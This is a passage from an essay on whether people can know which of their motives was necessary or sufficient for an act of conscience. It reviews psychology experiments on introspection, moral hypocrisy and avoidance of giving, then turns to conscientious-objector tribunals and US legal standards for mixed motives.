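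Independent raters found explanations of swapped photographs as emotional, specific and certain as explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues then tested 80 new participants and compared 163 explanations of undetected swaps with 228 explanations of real choices, using word counts and a computer analysis of meaning. They found very few differences. One participant, looking at a face they had rejected, said it reminded them of a good friend.

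When people explain why they chose a photograph that was secretly swapped for the one they picked, their explanation cannot describe what led to the choice. The experiment does not show that people also make up their explanations of real choices. A true explanation and an invented one can use the same words, so "I like big eyes" may be true of a real choice and false of a swapped one. The results do show that an outsider cannot easily tell the two apart by how they sound. Presumably the invented explanation does not sound wrong to a speaker who has not noticed the swap, either.

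Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. Corbyn reports in *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality* that they asked 160 volunteers to rate their agreement with twelve statements, some about general moral principles and others about issues in the news. A trick in the paper form then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged, so a person who had agreed with a claim now seemed to have agreed with its opposite. When asked to explain their ratings, 69% of the volunteers missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the view they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

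This matters more for conscience than the photographs do, because the volunteers sincerely gave moral reasons that could not have produced their original ratings. So a man who fluently explains why it was his duty to enlist shows that he can make a case for enlisting, which he might be able to do whatever his motive was.

But the volunteers had little at stake in rating a statement, and many may have had no settled opinion to defend. People can also know good arguments on both sides. The enlisting man is unlikely to be mistaken about whether he enlisted, and he probably thought about it for longer than anyone thinks about a survey item. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) reports that researchers have since extended the method to consumer choices and political preferences, and that many people miss the swaps even after allowing for attention and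 engagement with the task. These experiments don't measure how often people misreport their reasons for a choice they remember correctly.

### Guided interviews

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment but changed how they asked for an explanation. The experimenter again made three swaps per person. In two, the experimenter showed the photograph and asked for reasons, as before, and people detected about as few swaps as in the original experiment. In the third, the experimenter handed the photograph back face down and conducted a guided interview before the person saw it. People detected 80% of these swaps.

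The interviewer asks the person to return to the moment of choosing and describe what they were seeing, hearing and feeling. If the person begins to justify the choice or talk about what they generally like, the interviewer brings them back to that moment. Petitmengin and colleagues think that people normally remember much more about a decision than they realise, but give justifications instead of describing what they remember when someone simply asks them why. They agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but they think people can become aware of the process.

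The improvement is large, but the guided trials both gave people help with remembering and removed the misleading photograph while they were speaking. Either change might make someone more likely to notice the wrong face afterwards. Also, detecting a swap requires a person to remember *which* face they chose. Someone could remember this perfectly after describing the face for ten minutes and still be wrong about what made it attractive.

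If the man who enlisted had been interviewed this way that evening, he might have recalled the order in which his thoughts came, or a flush of shame when he passed a friend's house. Such details could help show which motive was active, but not what he would have done if one of the motives had been absent.

### Reporting how much each consideration counted

The evidence most favourable to self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They avoided the problem of group effects by collecting enough choices from each person to estimate what influenced that person. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, with nine features of each option set out in a table. Afterwards they reported how much each feature had counted. Morris and colleagues then estimated from the choices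 how much weight each person had given to each feature, and compared these estimates with the person's reports.

In the simplest model, a person multiplies the value of each feature by its weight, adds up the results and chooses the option with the higher total. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants chose this way, though earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did. The others used shortcuts, such as going by a single feature or giving equal weight to every feature they cared about, so the researchers also fitted models of these shortcuts. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, a study of political preferences, shows that such differences can also affect conclusions about how important a feature is to a group.

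The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the participants in the studies of homes relied on one feature, which makes an accurate report easy, but the averages for everyone else in the three studies were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were worse at saying how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

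Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, on terms that favoured the outsiders. Each outsider saw all of a participant's choices and earned more money for estimating that participant's weights more accurately. The participants had no such incentive but still did better, with an average correlation 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. They evidently had some information that their choices did not reveal. This information may have come from memories of similar choices, such as choosing a flat, rather than from introspection. But that explanation is less likely because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and outsiders who resembled the participant in age or background had no advantage.

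These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

Reports of weights are closer to what Broad's questions require than anything in the earlier experiments, because one can use weights to work out what someone would have chosen in a different case. In an invented example, a woman choosing between two homes gives size a weight of 0.8, the kitchen 0.3 and quiet 0.5. Home A is better than Home B by 0.5 on size and 0.5 on the kitchen, but worse by 0.6 on quiet. Size adds 0.40 to A's advantage and the kitchen adds 0.15, while the noise takes away 0.30, so she chooses A. If the kitchens had been the same, she would still have chosen A, by 0.10, so size was sufficient. If the sizes had been the same, she would have chosen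 B, so size was also necessary.

She can work this out if she knows her weights, but small errors can change the answer. In the first study of homes, reported weights differed from estimated ones by 0.13 on average. If her true weights were 0.67 for size and 0.63 for quiet, size would contribute about 0.34, less than the roughly 0.38 for noise, so size would not have been sufficient. Even someone who knows well what mattered to her may be unable to say whether one consideration would have been enough in a close case.

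Accuracy varied from near perfect to worse than chance. The method people used, how well the models fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions all predicted accuracy, but together they explained at most about a quarter of the variation. Morris and colleagues also measured personal traits such as attention and reasoning ability, and none reliably predicted accuracy. People who described themselves on questionnaires as insightful were no more accurate than others. So, at least for choices like these, a person's confidence in their self-knowledge is poor evidence that they have it.

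### Imagining not knowing what one knows

People who learn how something turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of past events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those he told of a particular outcome rated it as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The enlisting man may have the same trouble setting aside his dislike of being thought a coward, though a dislike may be harder or easier to set aside than a piece of information.

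Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded what high-school students thought about busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, some of the students discussed busing in small groups with a confederate of the experimenters, who argued persistently against their view. Most of those who had favoured busing came to oppose it. The experimenters then asked the students what their original opinions had been, and warned that they would check the answers. Students who had not taken part in the discussions remembered accurately, but those who had switched to opposing busing recalled having opposed it all along.

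A man who has come to believe since 1940 that the war was plainly just may make the same mistake. He would remember his sense of duty in 1940 as being as strong as it is now, and conclude that it would have been enough to make him enlist.

### When a report is likely to be accurate

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the real influence is plausible and comes readily to mind, and when there are few other plausible causes that had no effect. They also expected accuracy to fall with time, as people forget details and fill the gaps with conventional explanations. The studies by Morris and colleagues met most of these conditions. The features were listed in front of the participants, each was an obvious reason for choosing a home or a film, and the questions followed soon after the choices. The researchers had also told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they chose.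 The participants' advantage over outsiders suggests that people draw on more than shared theories under such conditions, contrary to Nisbett and Wilson's view.

The enlisting man can easily bring both motives to mind, and either would plausibly lead someone to enlist, so he can't use plausibility to choose between them. He also made the decision only once, so nobody can estimate his weights from a hundred similar decisions, and he may be looking back over many years. Morris and colleagues also warn that their results may not extend to social choices, where people may prefer not to know what influenced them.

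Few of the choices in these experiments involved conscience, and where people gave moral opinions they had nothing to gain or lose by them. The nearest exception is Bibb Latané and John Darley's work on bystanders, which Nisbett and Wilson summarise. When people overheard what sounded like someone having an epileptic seizure in another room, each was less likely to help the more of them there were. Latané and Darley asked their participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had affected them, and the participants kept saying it had not. People who only heard about the experiments also predicted it would make no difference. But a person who has failed to help has a strong motive to deny that something so trivial was the reason, so the participants' denials may not have been entirely sincere. The experiments also do not show whether those who helped would have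 done so if nobody could have found out.

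## Experiments that take the rival motive away

The enlisting man has to imagine choosing with nobody there to think him a coward. An experimenter can arrange such a choice for a group of people by hiding their conduct from anyone who might blame them, giving them an excuse, or letting them avoid a request altogether. If fewer of them then do the right thing, the rival motive was necessary for some people. Those who still do it had other motives that were sufficient.

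### Looking fair without being fair

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues gave people a way to look fair without giving anything up. *In a very different voice* (1997) describes an experiment in which each participant chose between a rewarding task and a dull one, leaving the other for a second participant, who did not really exist. Sixteen of 20 took the rewarding task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral.

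In the next study, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin as a moral way to decide. Ten of 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten took the rewarding task. A fair coin would have given it to about five of them, and the chance of nine or more wins in ten flips is about 1%. Nine of the ten who did not flip also took the rewarding task, so the other person was no more likely to get it when the coin was flipped. In a third study, participants could let the experimenter assign the tasks, and they were more likely to accept the assignment when it favoured them.

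If the wish to be fair had been strong enough to overcome the wish for the better task, about half of those who flipped the coin would have given that task up. To *look* fair, they only had to flip it. Yet in Batson's studies, people who flipped the coin and took the better task rated their conduct as more moral than people who took it without flipping rated theirs, and felt prouder and less guilty.

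About five of the ten would have won the flip honestly, and their justifiably high ratings might have raised the average. Batson, Thompson and Chen tested this explanation in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* and found no support for it. They also found none for the idea that people falsified the flip because they had lost sight of social standards.

It is less clear whether the cheats fooled themselves. In *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered whether people do this by misperceiving their behaviour as moral or by not comparing it with their standards, and reported evidence for the second. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* describes three later studies, with 256 participants, which suggest instead that the cheats knew what they were doing. People agreed to let an apparently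 fair coin settle the payments only if they could fudge the result. The difference matters for introspective reports because someone who cheats knowingly could truthfully say why he flipped the coin, if he had no reason to hide it, while someone who has deceived himself would sincerely give the wrong answer.

### Choosing not to look

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let people avoid learning whether their choices hurt someone else. They used a dictator game, in which one person (the dictator) decides how much money they and another person (the receiver) get. Dictators could take $6 and leave the receiver $1, or take $5 and leave $5. When they could see these amounts, 74% chose the equal split.

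In another version, a coin flip had already determined whether the receiver's two payments were swapped, so the option worth $6 to the dictator might give the receiver $5. Dictators could find out by clicking a button, but about half did not. Among those whose interests conflicted with the receiver's, only 37% chose the equal split, and everyone who had not looked took the $6.

Broad required a conscientious agent to have tried his utmost to learn the facts. A dictator who declines to look, when looking takes only a free click, has already failed that condition by the time he chooses an option. He can still tell himself that he has done no harm, since the receiver gets $3 on average whichever option he picks.

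Having to click may itself have affected the choice, since clicking takes a moment and people tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, therefore had dictators open one of two folders, marked "reveal" and "do not reveal", so that both options took the same effort. They also hid each dictator's choice from the experimenters. Fair choices fell from 78% (seven of nine dictators) to 22% (two of nine). The study confirms the direction of the effect, but with only 54 participants, half of them receivers, it gives little indication of its size.

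*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, gives a better estimate. When people could easily find out how their choice would affect others, 40 per cent chose not to, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people were told. That is less than half the drop in the original experiment. An excuse does not always reduce giving, however. In *The Limits of Moral Wiggle Room* (2026), Arroyos-Calvera and Sofianos studied games in which people pay into a common pot that benefits the whole group. They made the return on each contribution uncertain, which in some versions gave people a plausible excuse for paying little, but contributions did not change.

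### Paying to avoid a request

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked the "dictators" in a dictator game to divide $10 with an anonymous student in the same room. The dictators knew that the receiver would learn about the game. After they had decided, the experimenters offered them $9 to leave instead, in which case the receiver would get nothing and never hear about the game. Nobody who cared only about how the money was divided should have accepted, since a selfish dictator could keep all $10 and a generous one could keep $9 and give away $1.

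Eleven of the 40 dictators in the first study left, as did nine of 21 in a repeat of it. The experimenters also ran a private version in which receivers were never told about the game, and any gift arrived as an unexplained extra payment for another task. Only one of 24 dictators left that game. If people had left just because the experimenters offered the option, or to escape responsibility for the decision, they should have left the private game too.

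Across the two ordinary games, 17 of the 43 dictators who had planned to give something left instead. They were willing to give to a person who would know about the $10, but preferred to give nothing if the person would not know. Because each dictator was observed twice, the design can identify the individuals who would give only if the receiver knew, whereas a comparison between groups cannot.

Dana and colleagues explain the behaviour with a simple formula. Let *X* be the dictator's money, *m* the gift and μ the gift the dictator thinks the receiver expects. The dictator's satisfaction is

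*U* = *X* − *m* − α|μ − *m*|,

where α measures how much the dictator minds departing from that expectation. Take a dictator with $10 who thinks the receiver expects $5. If α is 0.5, keeping everything yields 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and giving $5 yields 5, so he keeps everything. If α is 2, keeping everything yields 0 and giving $5 yields 5, so he gives $5. One looks selfish and the other generous, but leaving with $9 yields 9 for both, because a receiver who has not heard of the game expects nothing. This fits the finding that people's planned gifts had little to do with whether they left.

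The formula is incomplete, because it includes no concern for the receiver. In the private game μ is zero, so the formula predicts that every dictator will give nothing, yet 13 of 24 gave something. The average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game run alongside it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Concern for the receiver's opinion cannot explain these gifts, but concern for the experimenters' opinion might, since people tend to give less when even the experimenters cannot see their choices.

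An older experiment by Gaertner (1973), which Dana and colleagues describe, produced the same pattern over the telephone. A caller whose voice suggested he was African American told white liberals and conservatives that he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime. If they stayed on the line, he asked them to ring for a tow truck. The liberals were more likely than the conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

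### Social pressure at the front door

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) reports an experiment outside the laboratory. In 2008 the researchers sent fundraisers to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago, collecting either for a well-liked local children's hospital or for an unfamiliar research centre in another state. Some households received no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and some flyers included a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed. The flyers allowed people who gave only because they disliked refusing to avoid the fundraiser, while those who wanted to give could arrange to be home.

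Without a flyer, about 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this by 9% and the flyer with the box by 23%. The plain flyer did not reduce giving. With the box, the share of households that gave fell by 28% for the hospital (from about 7%) and by 40% for the research centre (from about 5%). The loss was almost entirely in gifts of $10 or less. Only one household gave by post or online, so the people who avoided the visit were not donating in some other way.

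The hospital result depends on statistical adjustment. In the raw figures, slightly more households gave to the hospital when they had the box (7.9% against 6.8%). DellaVigna and colleagues did not run every version of the visit at every time, so they compared households visited by the same fundraiser on the same day. In that comparison, households with the box were less likely to give. The fall was not statistically significant for the hospital alone, but it was for both charities together.

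DellaVigna and colleagues also fitted a model of altruism and social pressure to the results. They estimated that refusing a fundraiser in person felt as bad as losing $3.75 when the fundraiser was collecting for the hospital, and $1.44 when it was for the research centre. By these estimates, half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit. Only small gifts declined, which would be hard to explain if the flyer had simply made the charity look less worthy. The researchers warn that people who gave at the door only under pressure may have given willingly to other causes. A donor can therefore lack a sufficient charitable motive for one gift and still be charitable.

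### From groups to individuals

As with the word pairs, a difference between groups does not show which people the change affected. In the hidden-consequences experiment, 74 percent of dictators chose fairly when they saw the amounts, compared with 37 percent when they could avoid seeing them. If the chance to stay ignorant made nobody fairer, half of the fair choosers in the first group would have chosen unfairly given that chance.

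Even that figure assumes that nobody behaves better when left an escape, though a few people might because they resent being cornered. Of the hundred dictators, 74 would be fair in the plain version and 63 would be unfair in the other, so between 37 and 63 would do both. This means that between 50% and 85% of those who are fair in the plain version need the consequences to be plain, and a larger sample would not narrow this range.

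Testing each person several times can help, though people may want each choice to look consistent with the last. *Wigglers and the Willing* reports experiments in Colombia and the United States in which the same people divided money between themselves and another person, divided it between two other people, and made a choice that offered plausible deniability. On average, as one might expect, people were most self-interested when they had deniability and least when they divided money between others. But only 8% of participants followed that pattern. About a third did not change their allocation, and most did not exploit the deniability. A cynical conclusion drawn from the average may therefore be false of most people.

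Taking away an audience can also change what people believe is right. A dictator might think it wrong to disappoint someone who is hoping for $5, but see no duty to surprise a stranger who is hoping for nothing. If he leaves with $9, he may be as conscientious as before but no longer believe he should give. A householder may think it rude to refuse a fundraiser in person but acceptable to tick a box. In both cases, removing the rival motive also weakens the moral motive to give.

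An experimenter also cannot assume that conscience favours the generous choice. Some participants told Dana and colleagues afterwards that one ought to keep all $10, and that others expected this. In Broad's terms, someone who believes he ought to keep the money but gives $5 out of embarrassment is acting against his conscience.

These experiments also do not show whether conscience was necessary. To test that, the experimenter would have to keep the audience and remove the belief that giving is right, which is much harder to arrange than an unexplained payment.

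### What people predict they would do

The experiments above measure what people do when circumstances change, while others test whether people can predict what they will do. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked Cornell students about a coming charity sale of daffodils. Eighty-three per cent predicted that they would buy at least one flower, and the students expected 56% of their peers to do so. When the sale took place, 43% did. In another of their studies, students predicted that they would give away $2.44 of a $5 payment and that others would give $1.83, while the actual average was $1.53.

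Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) found a much larger gap in *To Defy or Not to Defy*, where the right action meant opposing someone in authority. An experimenter in Amsterdam asked 149 students to write an enthusiastic statement urging friends to join a study of sensory deprivation, after telling them that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated. Students could comply, refuse, or report the study to an ethics committee using forms left in the room. The experimenters described the situation to another 138 students and asked what they and the average student would do.

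| Response | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

People can also underestimate how morally they will act. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (2011), Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould gave some students a mathematics test on a computer with a supposed fault that let them see the answers. Other students only read about the test and predicted how much they would cheat. The students who took the test cheated less than the others predicted they would themselves. They were also more physiologically aroused, and this arousal statistically accounted for the difference. Someone who only imagines cheating may not feel the unease that would stop them from doing it.

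Both kinds of error could have the same explanation. A person who predicts his behaviour by imagining a situation does not feel the pressure from an experimenter who expects compliance, or the sudden unease of being about to cheat. He may therefore overestimate or underestimate how well he would behave, depending on which feeling matters more in the situation. If this is right, the enlisting man cannot correct his judgement simply by assuming that he is less conscientious than he thinks.

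But he is looking back on a decision, not forecasting one. He knows that he enlisted, and he may remember how frightened he was and what he thought when his friends spoke to him. The students in Amsterdam had to imagine all of this. However, he also has a past decision to defend, and his memory may have changed. We therefore cannot infer from the studies of prediction how accurate he is likely to be, and he could be more or less accurate than a forecaster.

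An experimenter could test judgements like his more directly by asking people who had given money in an ordinary dictator game whether they would still have given if the receiver had known nothing. In the second study by Dana and colleagues, 76% gave in the ordinary game and 54% in the private one. If those figures held in a much larger sample, and secrecy made nobody more generous, about 71% of the givers would have given anyway. If 95% of the givers said they would have, at least 24% of the givers would be wrong.

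### Oneself and other people

Broad thought that other people's motives are harder to judge than one's own. The daffodil study seems to count against him, since students' predictions were 40 percentage points too high for themselves and only 13 too high for their peers. Epley and Dunning attributed the difference partly to how participants used evidence about people's general behavior. They used it to predict what others would do but neglected it when predicting what they would do themselves.

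However, estimating how many students will buy a flower is different from knowing whether a particular student will. Suppose that, of a hundred students, 83 say they will buy one and 43 do, the rates Epley and Dunning found. At best, all 43 buyers are among the 83, and the 17 who said they would not buy are also right, so 60 students predict their own behavior correctly. An observer who expects 56% to buy, and so guesses "yes" for each student, is right only 43 times, even though this estimate of the total is closer than the students' 83%. An observer who knows the true rate and guesses "no" for each student is right 57 times.

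So someone who knows well how people behave can judge a stranger almost as accurately as the stranger can, but an observer with a poor idea of the general rate may do far worse. The students in Amsterdam, for example, expected more than a third of others to report the study, about four times as many as did. If they had judged someone who claimed to have complied only under pressure, many of them would probably have underestimated how strong that pressure was.

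## How tribunals and courts judge motive

A tribunal must decide whether a man acted from conscience, because it must either exempt him or send him into the army, whereas a psychologist can leave the question open. British tribunals decided thousands of claims of conscientious objection during the Second World War. American courts face a similar problem when an employer had both a lawful and an unlawful reason for dismissing someone, and have worked out explicit rules for it.

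### The British tribunals

Bristol Radical History Group's *The South West Tribunal* reports that under the 1939 Act a man could object to being on the military register, performing military service, or performing combatant duties. It says the government allowed objections because many objectors had shown in the First World War how firmly they held their beliefs. The Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, told Parliament that trying to force such people was useless and exasperating.

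According to *World war 2*, a page from The Men Who Said No, a history project on conscientious objectors, each tribunal was chaired by a lawyer, usually a county court judge without his robes. Each panel had a trade unionist and no army representative. Applicants usually sent in a written statement and then answered the panel's questions, and they could bring letters or witnesses. Figures in Hansard show how often the tribunals chose each of the four possible outcomes in the 8,335 cases heard by 24 February 1940.

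| Decision | Men | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt without conditions | 1,078 | 13% |
| Exempt on condition of doing civilian work | 3,738 | 45% |
| Non-combatant duties in the armed forces | 2,040 | 24% |
| Removed from the register of objectors | 1,479 | 18% |

By June 1948, 64,168 men had provisionally registered as objectors since the outbreak of war, and tribunals had exempted 3,809 of them unconditionally and 29,362 on condition that they did civilian work, according to Hansard (1948). Northumbria University's *British Conscientious Objectors during the Second World War* gives 12,204 refusals, while The Men Who Said No's *Conscientious objection* gives about 18,000. One count may date from before appeals and the other from after, since about a third of applicants appealed and the appeal tribunals revised about half of those decisions, or roughly one in six of all decisions. Half is a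 high rate if both panels had the same evidence, though some men may have presented new evidence on appeal.

A panel could check whether a man's answers agreed with his statement, how long he had held his views, and whether he had ever acted on them when doing so was to his disadvantage. These facts are evidence of whether he sincerely believed that fighting was wrong, but they are much weaker evidence of whether he would have refused to fight if he had not been afraid. Broad thought this was a strong reason to have neither tribunals nor exemptions on grounds of conscience, though he conceded that there were opposing reasons, which Parliament had found weightier.

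His criticism assumes that the tribunals had to decide whether a man's refusal was a conscientious action in Broad's sense. But under the Act they had to decide whether the man conscientiously objected, which can be read as meaning only that he sincerely thought it wrong to fight. On this reading, a man could be terrified of the front and still have a valid claim.

What objectors did after their hearings sometimes provided better evidence about their motives. Those who took up farm work or forestry did what a man who merely wanted to avoid danger would also have been glad to do, so it means little that courts convicted only 349 men for breaking the conditions of their exemption. But Northumbria University's account also mentions objectors who served in bomb disposal units. If fear alone would have kept such a man out of the infantry, it should have kept him out of bomb disposal too. His choice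 therefore suggests that his conscience was necessary for his refusal to fight. (It does not prove this, because the chance to save lives may have given him a reason to face danger that ordinary soldiering did not.)

### How American boards judged sincerity

American law exempted anyone whose religious training and belief made him "conscientiously opposed to participation in war in any form". In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how a draft board could tell whether a man met this description.

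Philip Witmer, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in a hat factory. In January 1951 he asked for exemption as a farmer, promising to raise production on his father's land and "contribute a satisfactory amount for the war effort". In the same papers he claimed to be a conscientious objector, and wrote "Does not apply" beside the question about being a minister. His local board rejected both claims. Eight days later he asked for exemption as a minister, and within another week he left the factory.

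The case then went to an appeal board, which first had to refer it to the Department of Justice. The FBI investigated and found people who called Witmer "very religious and very sincere". Witmer told a hearing officer that he could not accept even non-combatant service, because the boy who makes the snowballs is as responsible as the boy who throws them. The hearing officer believed him, but the Department did not, because his statements were inconsistent. The appeal board also turned him down. Witmer refused to join the army, and a court convicted him.

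The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It called sincerity "purely a subjective question" and said outward facts matter only as evidence of what the man believes. A claim to be a minister is different, because a board can settle it by looking at what the man does. The Court found nothing shifty in Witmer's manner, so it turned to his record. He had offered to help the war effort and later rejected even indirect help. He had claimed to be a minister only after his other claims had failed, and he had offered no evidence of having spoken against war before.

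Some of these facts count more heavily against Witmer than others. A sincere objector who expects a board to disbelieve him has as much reason as a fraud to try every other exemption, so the number of claims shows little. The Court noted that Jehovah's Witnesses regard all their members as ministers, and that claiming to be one would not ordinarily reflect on a Witness's good faith. Witmer's offer to contribute to the war effort is more damaging because it directly conflicts with what he said about snowballs. But even that conflict might show that he had thought harder about his position between January and the hearing.

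The Court could overturn the board's decision only if there was "no basis in fact" for it, and the inconsistencies were a basis, so the Court did not have to decide whether Witmer was sincere. Ten years later, in *United States v. Seeger*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that boards may not reject a belief because they find it incomprehensible.

### Why sincerity is not enough for Broad

A man can sincerely believe that fighting is wrong and still refuse to fight only because he is afraid. Suppose his belief pulls him towards refusing with a strength of 3 and his fear of death with a strength of 6, while his motives for joining up, including his dislike of being thought a coward, have a combined strength of 5. A tribunal that could read his mind would find his belief genuine. But his fear alone would have been enough to make him refuse, and without it he would have joined up despite his belief.

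Whether the law should exempt him depends on why it exempts anyone. If Chamberlain was right that compelling objectors is futile, the law should exempt those who would hold out against punishment, and someone with a sincere but weak conscience might not. If instead the state ought not to make people do what they believe to be wrong, his sincerity is enough, whatever else moved him, and the tribunals did not need to answer Broad's question.

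### The teacher who telephoned a radio station

American courts have to ask a counterfactual question when an employer acts from mixed motives. For free speech claims, the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977).

Fred Doyle was an untenured teacher in Ohio. In February 1971 his principal sent teachers a memorandum on dress, and Doyle passed its contents to a disc jockey at a Cincinnati radio station, which announced the dress code as news. About a month later the school board decided not to rehire him. When Doyle asked why, the superintendent cited a lack of tact, mentioning the call to the radio station and obscene gestures Doyle had made to students in the cafeteria. Doyle had also called students "sons of bitches" and argued with cafeteria staff about how much spaghetti they had served him.

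The First Amendment protected the telephone call but not the gestures. The trial judge found that the call had played a "substantial part" in the board's decision, and ordered the board to take Doyle back and pay his lost wages. The Supreme Court unanimously set this judgment aside. Under the trial judge's rule, a teacher about to lose his job because of his record could make his job more secure by criticising the school in public. The Court held that a teacher who speaks out should end up neither better nor worse off than if he had kept quiet.

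The Court therefore divided the question into two steps. Doyle first had to show, and did, that the Constitution protected his call and that the call was a "motivating factor" in the decision. The board then had to show that it would probably have made the same decision if he had never called the station. Showing that it *could* have let him go was not enough, because it could lawfully have dismissed an untenured teacher for no reason at all.

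The board's task resembles Broad's test of whether a motive was necessary, but Broad takes away the motive itself, which can leave a strange person whose behaviour is hard to predict. The Court's test reduces this problem by taking away the event that prompted the motive instead. A judge imagines the same board members, with the same dislike of bad publicity, in a year when Doyle did not make the telephone call.

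The trial judge returned to the original record and found that the board would have let Doyle go because of the other incidents. The Sixth Circuit upheld that finding in *Doyle v. Mt Healthy City School District Board of Education* (1982) and remarked on Doyle's "very quick temper". Doyle had won the first trial on the same evidence, but he lost the second because the judge was answering a different question.

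The appeal court singled out two incidents, one of which, the name-calling, the superintendent's letter had not mentioned. An employer can therefore succeed by citing a reason it did not give at the time. This is sensible if the letter was incomplete, but it also lets an employer search the file afterwards for grounds that sound sufficient. The psychological experiments give some reason to worry about this, since people readily explain their choices with plausible reasons that were not the cause.

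### Four ways to judge mixed motives

Other areas of American law ask different questions. Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, surveyed them and found that courts nearly always use one of four standards. In the case of an employer with one lawful and one unlawful motive, they are:

- **Any motive:** the employer is liable if the unlawful motive was present at all.
- **But-for:** the employer is liable unless the lawful motive would have been enough without the unlawful one.
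- **Primary motive:** the employer is liable if the unlawful motive was the stronger.
- **Sole motive:** the employer is liable only if there was no lawful motive.

The invented numbers from the enlistment case show how much depends on the choice. Suppose an employer dismisses a worker both for lateness and from prejudice, and the opposing considerations, such as the trouble of finding a replacement, have a strength of 5.

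| Prejudice | Lateness | Any motive | But-for | Primary | Sole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | Liable | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| 7 | 6 | Liable | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |
| 3 | 4 | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| 3 | 6 | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

Courts apply the primary-motive standard to legislatures that redraw electoral districts partly on racial grounds, and to taxpayers who deduct the cost of a trip that mixed business with pleasure. In many states, a landowner is liable for building a wall to spite a neighbour only if spite was his sole motive. Mt. Healthy applied a but-for test instead.

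Verstein points out that a judge can apply the but-for standard by examining only the lawful motive, because prejudice was necessary only if lateness alone would not have been enough. The judge in Doyle's case never had to decide whether the board would have dropped him for the radio call alone. Broad's definition of a predominantly conscientious action is more demanding, because it requires an answer about each motive.

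Verstein thinks even the Supreme Court got this wrong in *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985). The case concerned a provision of Alabama's constitution that took the vote from people convicted of certain crimes. The state argued that the framers had wanted to exclude poor whites as well as black voters. The Court declared racism a but-for motive, although the trial court had not established how strong the other motive was. The Court could not know whether racism had been necessary without knowing whether the wish to exclude poor whites would have been enough on its own.

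### "Motivating factor" and "but-for"

Employment discrimination law uses two of these standards, and Congress and the courts have changed where each applies. *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned Ann Hopkins, who had failed to become a partner in an accounting firm. Some colleagues found her harsh with staff, and the head of her department had advised her to "walk more femininely". No single opinion won a majority, but six justices agreed that once Hopkins had shown that her sex played a real part in the decision, the firm could win only by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

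Four of the justices said that sex plays a motivating part in a decision if the employer, asked for its reasons at that moment and answering truthfully, would have included the applicant's sex. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers show the weakness of this definition, because they left out the position of the stockings even though, as far as anyone can tell, they answered truthfully. An employer that didn't notice its prejudice affecting how it read a woman's file could pass the test in the same way. Verstein thinks the law generally counts only conscious motives.

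The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made the rule more favourable to employees. An employer is liable if race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor in its decision, even if it would have made the same decision anyway. An employer that proves it would have done so does not have to pay damages or reinstate the employee, but a court can still order it to stop discriminating and pay the employee's legal fees.

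Verstein argues that "motivating factor" here means any motive, however slight. Suppose an employer's motives for dismissing a worker are lateness, with a strength of 4.9, and prejudice, with a strength of 0.2, while the motives against dismissal have a strength of 5. The employer would not have dismissed the worker without the prejudice. If courts ignored tiny motives, this worker would fail the "motivating factor" test but pass the but-for test, which everyone agrees is harder to meet. Verstein also looked for employment cases in which a court applying the "motivating factor" test found an unlawful motive but the employer still escaped liability, and found none.

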